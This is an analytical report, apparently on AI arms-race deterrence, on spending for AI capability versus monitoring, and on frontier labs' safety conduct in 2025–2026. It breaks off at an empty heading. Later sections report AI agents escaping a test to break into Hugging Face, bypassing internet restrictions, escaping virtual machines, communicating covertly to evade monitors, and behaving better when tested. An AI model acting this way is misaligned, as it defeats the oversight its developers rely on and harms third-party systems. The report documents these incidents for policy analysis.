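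Katzke and Futerman start from almost the same premises as the defenders of MAIM but conclude that a race would be self-defeating, because it risks attack, loss of control and concentrated power at home. They argue that the premises imply that loss of control is more likely, because only an extremely rapid jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, and such a jump leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

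A state building superintelligence can avoid the danger of attack only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence means, do not know about the project, or expect to win the race themselves. If rivals do not understand, the state has nobody to race against. A project of that size is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals expect to win, the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Rivals who can steal the research will keep pace with the leader, and rivals who cannot will have more reason to attack.

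Katzke and Futerman also show why a government might race anyway. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they think there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which they regard as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. They will build it, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building it from 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse that choice without making the technology any safer.

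Katzke and Futerman think that fear of war might be enough to enforce a treaty, while Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states will break one that has no threat of force behind it. These positions are closer than they seem, because both rely on rivals' fear of attack. Katzke and Futerman treat that fear as a reason to negotiate, while the defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want governments to build it up by keeping cyber forces ready and publishing warnings.

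The Manhattan Trap argument persuades only people who accept its premises, as Katzke and Futerman intended. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a large but temporary advantage would not think that advantage worth a war, and would have less reason to fear that its rivals did. It could race with less danger of attack, and the case for the other two dangers would need separate evidence.

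Rendall and colleagues add that China may not be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims of such a race mainly to American sources, many of them in the technology industry. If he is right, an American programme to prepare sabotage could provoke the race it was meant to control. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret project, and Arnold's warning about hidden progress applies here too.

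Their own remedies are less ambitious. They doubt that limits on chips can last, because better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They favour sharing research on how to control AI, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its system. This needs no treaty or inspectors, and the United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

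Two of the RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, in place of threats of preventive war. Under MAIM, by contrast, states would limit resilience. An attacker gains less from hitting a project that can recover, so neither side needs to hurry. But if one state is seeking dominance, resilience also protects its project.

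Sarah Kreps argues in *Racing Toward Clarity*, an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development of AGI could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay among works behind the hope that AGI would be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that cause wars.

States may be most tempted to attack while they are unsure who will gain an advantage and how large it will be, so shortening that period could mean fewer chances for a mistake. Better AI might also interpret satellite pictures or check compliance with a treaty. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence. If so, reaching superintelligence quickly would carry less risk of leaving one country dominant.

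But faster development would add stability only if monitoring and defence improved before the ability to attack, and a general acceleration does not ensure that order. It also leaves governments less time to build an inspection system, and the same advance that helps a state understand its rival's intentions may help it find the rival's submarines.

### What security leaders told OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes frontier AI and has an interest in how governments see it, interviewed senior national security leaders about these issues. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and International Security* that none of the leaders felt confident predicting the future or thought the best course of action was known. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it could not add four-digit numbers. Many interviewees worried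 less about superintelligence than about whether armed forces could use existing AI.

Pruet and colleagues explain part of the disagreement with a simple scenario in which one country leads and the other is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker country can tolerate its position, and attacking would leave it worse off than waiting. If a small increase in resources can produce a sudden jump to decisive advantage, an attack becomes more attractive. The prediction behind MAIM assumes such jumps are possible. If progress is gradual, rivals would not carry out the threat, though they would also have less need of it.

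They describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields and ordinary in others. A sudden gain in cyberattack capability, for example, could alarm a rival without giving anyone general dominance. A government would then have to decide whether a single dangerous ability justified sabotage.

Pruet and colleagues also propose two simple measures of the AI resources available to a country: how much useful AI output it can sustain, and how long it would take to redirect its computing power in a national emergency. They also want to know whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. If it can, a rival will learn little about the danger by counting buildings and chips.

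### MAIM and nuclear retaliation compared

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with MAD is a teaching aid and that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. That is reasonable, but the differences between MAIM and MAD still affect how stable the standoff would be.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Second strike | Weapons survive an attack and strike back | Rivals must act before the project succeeds |
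| Attribution | The victim must know who attacked | The project stops whoever did it, but the victim may blame the wrong state |
| Red line | The use of a nuclear weapon | The start of an intelligence recursion, or another agreed limit |
| Timing | Can wait until after the attack | Must fit between detection and completion |
| Cost | Weapons that survive, and warning systems | Continuous surveillance, cyber forces and inspections |

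A nuclear state with missiles hidden at sea can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate later. Wohlstetter's argument for protecting bombers rested on this advantage. But a state can sabotage an AI project only until the project succeeds, so if it is unsure when that will happen, it has a reason to act early. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also depends on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Nuclear weapons discourage rivals from escalating too far against the state whose project they sabotage, and allow that state to threaten a response if they do.

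Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that states may be unable to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. They are right that the prospect of losing the project deters either way. But they also expect early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A developer that blames a software fault for a failed run has received no warning, and one that suspects sabotage may retaliate against an innocent state.

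Critics say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous, is one, and that deterrence can work without precision. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no one has taken down the power grid. This suggests that an imprecise threat can deter, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Recursion is also difficult to use as a threshold because researchers can hand over their work to AI a little at a time, so there may be no particular day on which the research becomes fully autonomous.

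Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier limit with a wider margin. An earlier limit gives states more time to respond, but it also covers more harmless work, which causes more false alarms and makes compliance more burdensome. The victim of a nuclear attack does not face this trade-off, because it knows the attack has happened.

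Saboteurs have one cost advantage. If a state has to spend several hundred billion dollars to bury its data centres, and rivals can still reach them through spies and hackers, protection looks like a poor investment. Missile defence had a similar problem, because the defender had to spend several dollars to cancel one dollar of attack. But a saboteur has to pay for intelligence as well as weapons. A nuclear state could threaten retaliation without knowing what went on inside its rival's laboratories, whereas a state that relies on MAIM has to keep monitoring them for as long as the standoff lasts.

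## Spending records: what is paid for capability, monitoring and defence

The surveillance that MAIM requires would need annual funding. Governments spend little on monitoring AI, and companies rarely publish what they spend on making it safe. Figures for AI as a whole are easier to find. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. That is about 1.2 percent of the world's annual output of roughly $115 trillion.

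Investment on this scale adds to the pressure to race. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, and Mills points out that AI companies will have to outpace their competitors to profit from their spending.

### Public money for using AI

In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research, although its senior science adviser expected total federal science funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The programme, the Genesis Mission, has funded nearly 300 projects. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes one by Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who develops AI that designs synthetic genomes. His grant could count as capability spending, because it pays for new AI methods,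 or as ordinary science. It might even count as defence if the work led to a medicine that helped in an outbreak.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the Department of Defense's budget. He used the figure to dispute the idea of an arms race in spending. In his view, countries are competing over whose armed forces can put AI to use.

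Scharre's figure is a rough estimate that does not correspond to a single line in the budget, and it depends on the definition of military AI. Counting only the software that steers an autonomous drone would give a much lower share than counting the whole aircraft. A low military share is weak evidence against a race to build frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of that work.

### Testing, export controls and verification

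The main US government office for testing advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of around $80 million.

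The US economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends some 60 times as much on its institute relative to its economy. The two countries face about the same danger from a badly tested model, and most of the leading companies are American. The gap probably reflects political choices more than estimates of what testing requires. The United States can also learn from British tests without paying for them.

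CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists CAISI at $11.0 million and shows a request to raise this to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The increase would pay for monitoring, through tests of whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, but also for promoting American AI abroad.

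Federal Budget IQ reports that the fiscal 2026 agreement in Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, the office that tests frontier models.

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to either. Federal Budget IQ notes that the agency's scientific research budget rose by $392 million in fiscal 2026. But Gates and Szakal show that $405.3 million of that budget went to projects chosen by members of Congress, up from nothing the year before. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by $13.3 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested 28 percent less for NIST as a whole, excluding those projects, but two and a half times as much for CAISI.

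The United States spends far more on controlling exports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill that would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricts sales of AI chips and other sensitive technology. The committee listed $235 million for the bureau for fiscal 2026. Export controls could count as monitoring, because officials track who buys advanced chips, or equally as part of the race, because they help the United States stay ahead of China.

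The smallest sums go to verification. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how others use AI computing power, and they call even that number optimistic. They wrote the paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

The proposal for a larger CAISI, with 184 staff and $84 million a year, would cost about $457,000 per person. If the 50 verification specialists each cost as much, the whole field spends about $23 million a year. The cost per person would be higher for a team that rents a lot of computing power and lower for an academic group.

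Spending on defence against AI-assisted attacks is hard to separate from spending on older programmes. A hospital that updates its software protects itself against human hackers as well as AI, and a stockpile of masks is useful whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Foundations also pay for safety research, but their grants often cover several years, so adding up the announcements would not give an annual total.

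| Item | Amount | Payer and period | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI | More than $7 trillion | Mostly companies, next five years | A forecast that includes serving customers | Mills |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | US government, pledged in 2026 | AI for scientific research | Kovac |
| Military AI | About 1% of the defence budget | US government, 2025 | Scharre's estimate | Rodriguez |
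| Export controls | $235 million | US government, fiscal 2026 | Many technologies besides AI chips | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| NIST's AI research | At least $55 million | US government, fiscal 2026 | Measurement and standards, including CAISI | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI | $10–11 million | US government, fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards and promotion of American AI | ABC News; Gates and Szakal |
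| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | UK government, per year | Eight times CAISI's allocation | ABC News |
| Verification research | About $23 million | Various, per year | 50 people at $457,000 each | Calculated from Fist and colleagues |
| Companies' own safety research | Mostly unpublished | AI companies | No common definition | – |

### From 140,000 to 1 down to 19 to 1

Dividing $1.4 trillion by CAISI's $10 million gives a ratio of 140,000 to 1. This ratio compares a forecast of private spending with one small office of one government. A broader count of monitoring or a narrower count of capability would make the ratio much smaller. In the table, the $370 million is the sum of NIST's AI work, the British institute and US export controls. The last two rows depend on invented shares.

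| Counted as capability | Counted on the other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All AI scaling, $1.4 trillion | CAISI, $10 million | 140,000 to 1 |
| All AI scaling | NIST's AI work and the UK institute, $135 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| All AI scaling | The same plus US export controls, $370 million | 3,800 to 1 |
| A tenth of AI scaling, $140 billion | $370 million | 380 to 1 |
| A tenth of AI scaling | The same plus companies' own safety work at 5 percent of capability spending, $7.4 billion in all | 19 to 1 |

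The last row matters most because a modest amount of safety research inside companies would exceed all the public money in the table. If companies spent 1 percent of the $1.4 trillion on safety, that would be $14 billion, nearly 40 times the $370 million. We can't know the ratio even roughly if we can only guess at the companies' safety spending, even if we know the public budgets exactly.

The share that goes to capability is almost as uncertain. Cloud companies build data centres largely to rent computing power to customers, who may use it for anything from translation to drug design. A frontier developer's own use can be very different. In the company accounts that Gan cites, serving paying customers took only a minority of compute spending. That company is one buyer among many, so its split cannot be applied to the whole $1.4 trillion.

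Some work also improves both capability and safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it more useful, and it makes it safer because the chatbot is less likely to do something its user did not want. Suppose a company spends $100 million on such training and would have spent $90 million for commercial reasons alone. It could report all $100 million as safety spending, even though safety concerns account for only $10 million.

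No version of the ratio can show over-investment in the main sense, because competitors might refuse a binding limit on spending when the ratio is 140,000 to 1 and be eager for one when it is 19 to 1, if they thought the danger was much greater in the second case.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to the promised amount.

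Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise applied only to the compute secured by mid-2023. If the company's total capacity had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been 10 percent of the total after one year, 5 percent after two and 1.25 percent after four. A lasting commitment would have to be a share of the company's current compute, and someone outside the company would have to be able to check it.

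Nobody outside the companies can now compare what they spend on capability, monitoring and defence. Fist and colleagues list facts that would help the public understand AI research, including how a company divides its compute among its activities. Companies disclose most of these facts only to a limited extent or not at all, and US law requires very little such disclosure. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing risk, but the plans need not include budgets.

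Fist and colleagues propose categories that would divide compute among the stages of training, other research and commercial use. Safety research could fall under either of the first two, so a company could publish every figure and still not reveal its safety spending. Gan assumes a 5 percent safety share in his models because the actual share is unknown.

### How much monitoring would be enough

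Adequate monitoring might cost a tiny fraction of what capability costs. One method that Fist and colleagues describe uses electricity meters. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in large peaks. Answering customers' questions usually takes less power and keeps power use steadier. A simple meter might therefore reveal whether a site is training a model, without exposing any code or data. Researchers don't yet know whether the method would work against an operator that disguised its training or tampered with the meter.

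Another method is to rerun a random sample of a data centre's jobs and check that the results match what the operator declared. The number of checks does not have to grow with the size of the data centre. If 1 percent of the jobs break the rules, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the site runs 30,000 jobs or 30 million.

That holds only if cheating takes up a fixed share of the jobs. If a cheater needs only one forbidden job among 30 million, 300 checks will almost certainly miss it. Random checks cannot find undeclared data centres, so Fist and colleagues also want intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power.

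For Plan A, Kokotajlo estimated that putting verification equipment into data centres would cost 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. If the entire $1.4 trillion went on new data centres, the equipment would cost $1.4 billion to $14 billion a year. That is roughly 60 to 600 times the $23 million estimated for verification research, but at most 1 percent of the spending on capability.

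Biological defence is less likely to be cheap than cyber defence. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, equipment and stocks of medicine, which AI does less to help produce quickly. They conclude that a biological attack is cheaper and quicker to prepare than the defence against it. Spending that is ample for cyber defence, where patches are cheap to copy, could therefore be far too low for biological defence.

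The value of a defensive measure also does not depend on how much anyone spends on capability. Fist and colleagues estimate that a national early-warning system for new pathogens would cost $80 million a year. If a catastrophic outbreak would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The system would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.8 percent, and the calculation would be the same if AI companies halved or doubled their budgets.

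### Missing tools and unpublished tests

Better evidence of under-spending would be useful work left undone for lack of money, such as a test an evaluator could not afford or a tool engineers know how to build but have not built.

Verification comes closest to that description. Fist and colleagues find that most of the promising technologies do not yet have a working prototype, and they call access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck. One modern AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack of connected chips can cost more than $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's annual allocation. An ideal cluster for building and attacking prototypes might cost tens of millions. That would use up CAISI's budget for several years, but AI companies and their suppliers spend more in an average hour, at the Goldman Sachs rate of about $160 million.

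Small sums have produced large improvements in a related field, zero-knowledge proofs. This cryptographic method would let a company prove which model produced an answer without revealing anything else, but it is still far too slow for frontier systems. Fist and colleagues report that an industry-funded competition with just over $4 million in prizes led to average speed gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. This suggests that the next few million dollars for verification could achieve a lot, but it does not guarantee it, because competition organisers choose problems they expect somebody to solve.

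A shortage of funds is only part of the explanation. The US National Science Foundation has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for research organisations that tackle problems too large for a university laboratory. Fist and colleagues think some of it could go to verification without a new vote in Congress. Verification also needs people who understand both chips and security, and AI companies can pay them very well.

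Tools for monitoring AI systems in everyday use are missing too. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the workshop report, which NIST published in November. Ordinary security software monitors networks, computers and user accounts, and may not detect when hidden instructions in a document take over an AI agent or when the agent does something nobody authorised. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can behave differently under similar conditions.

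Some of the participants sell security products and would profit from new requirements, but the gaps they described fit the events of that summer. Fist and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that reached the open internet from inside the company and broke into other companies' systems because OpenAI's monitoring and controls were not good enough. It is unclear whether more spending would have prevented this, because a company can have plenty of money for monitoring and still not know what to look for.

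At CAISI, a lack of money is hard to separate from other failures. ABC News reports that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. A director hired in April had lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, and staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. A larger budget could pay for more tests, but it would not fill the director's post or get the results published.

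OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has an obvious interest in having the public pay to test its products, but competing companies also tend to underfund shared safety work such as testing. The administration's request for $28.0 million suggests that it, too, considered $11.0 million too little for what it wanted CAISI to do.

Government money also arrives slowly. Gates and Szakal show that NIST was already working on its fiscal 2028 request in June 2026, at least 15 months before it could spend the money. Fist and colleagues estimate that the cyber capabilities of AI systems double about every five months. At that rate, they would double three times in 15 months, and officials who had budgeted for the threat at the time of the request would face one eight times as capable when they could first spend the money.

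## What firms did under competitive pressure in 2025 and 2026

A company can move chips and staff within days, without waiting for its next budget as a government must. AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, so the best evidence of how they respond to competition is what they did when safety and speed conflicted. Such conflicts arose several times in 2026, and most accounts of them come from the companies themselves.

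### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not do so. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

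Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite without mentioning the pledge. It had found the capability levels hard to measure. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing did not prove the danger was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

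The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

A promise that holds only while a firm has a comfortable lead lapses when the race is close. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts the least safety in close races.

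In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the safeguards its policy required against chemical and biological misuse, at what it calls reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels whose requirements it expected to be much harder to meet, so nobody knows whether the old pledge would ever have led the company to hold back a model.

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfil. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version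 3.0.

### OpenAI stops training and starts again

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

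On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and restarted on 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) cites the July incident and early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules.

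OpenAI also gave safety research priority in the move to more secure computing environments. Its monitoring already covered high-risk internal uses and frontier reinforcement learning, and it extended this to more of the work in which models use tools. Automated classifiers now examine a model's activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

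OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used for the activity being monitored. A company that used a quarter of its compute for such activity would therefore need 5 percent more compute in total. This estimate is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023. OpenAI says the tighter security as a whole caused significant costs and delays, but it did not quantify them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

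The new controls soon failed. OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them a stored copy of part of the web, but on 20 September a model used a configuration error to get past this restriction. OpenAI paused frontier training again and had teams of its strongest hacking models attack its own research systems. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says the agents escaped from virtual machines and found hidden ways to communicate through the hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

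OpenAI has since reserved what it calls substantial compute for continuous attacks of this kind. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's first slowdown was less visible. The company said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

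Pausing training is less of a sacrifice than it might seem, because a company can use the chips to serve customers or for safety research in the meantime. It still loses time, and how much that matters depends on whether its rivals pause too.

### A model held back and a model for defenders

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users set (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of how the company is pacing its releases. It also describes a requirement for "safety cases", documented arguments that a model is safe enough to move to the next stage.

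This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product for safety, because the model existed and had a planned release date. OpenAI probably lost little by it, since it had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and still had a new flagship to sell.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking. It gave the full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Early access gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have tools as good.

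The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's agents found during tests in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. An attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's systems. Programmers had fixed the underlying error in February without realising it was a security problem, but nobody had released a new version. Brotli's maintainers released an update after OpenAI reported the flaw.

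Askell and colleagues' analysis implies that companies will underfund protection of this kind because most of the benefit goes to others. Defender-first release partly avoids this problem, because companies and governments will pay for tools that protect their own systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in October that the tools the company had built around its hacking models should become central to how defenders protect themselves.

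But the company has to build the attacking ability to sell the defence, so the product gives it another reason to spend on capabilities. The defenders' head start also lasts only until a competitor or a thief has a similar model. Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and some operators of critical systems take longer than that to install a patch.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

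A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to any rival that doesn't. In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central claim was that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Manton Reece, 2026).

The letter asks for the means to slow down but does not yet call for a slowdown, which may explain why people with different views supported it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, records that Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter and that Anthropic endorsed it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who also signed, went further and said that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Altman did not go that far, but he said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society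 time to "harden".

In September Amodei called for AI development to slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

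He thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 could not deceive people well or act for long on their own, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He argued that an extra year or two now would let researchers study the faults in systems that have them. Gan's models depend on a similar assumption.

Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, check whether it kept its safety promises, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The next step is harder because some agreements between competitors to slow down would face legal obstacles,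 and Amodei said such agreements would need government support.

Altman replied that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

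Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. He implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If companies reliably delay dangerous models, an agreement would add little. A company that is behind also has more to lose from a common slowdown than the leaders do, because catching up would be harder.

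Few of the supporters actually slowed down. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work inside the company. The team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

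Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave METR employee-level access. METR's team cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot block publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thought a removal was justified. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

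Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need this kind of access because they used to see only the finished model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened before that stage, while OpenAI was still testing its agents. A finished model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

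A pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 supports the argument. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

Six evaluators are few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

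Cost probably doesn't explain the small number. The proposal for a larger CAISI works out to $457,000 per person, and at that rate six people would cost about $2.7 million a year, a trivial amount for a company that sells shares to the public. But trained evaluators are scarce, and each one who is admitted learns secrets that a competitor would want. The ban on seeing how the models are built suggests that Anthropic also worries about such leaks. Rival states face the same trade-off when they consider admitting inspectors.

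OpenAI took longer and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

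In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could learn less even with formal access, because they rely on employees to tell them much of what they need to know.

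### Six weeks, and a 14-day wait

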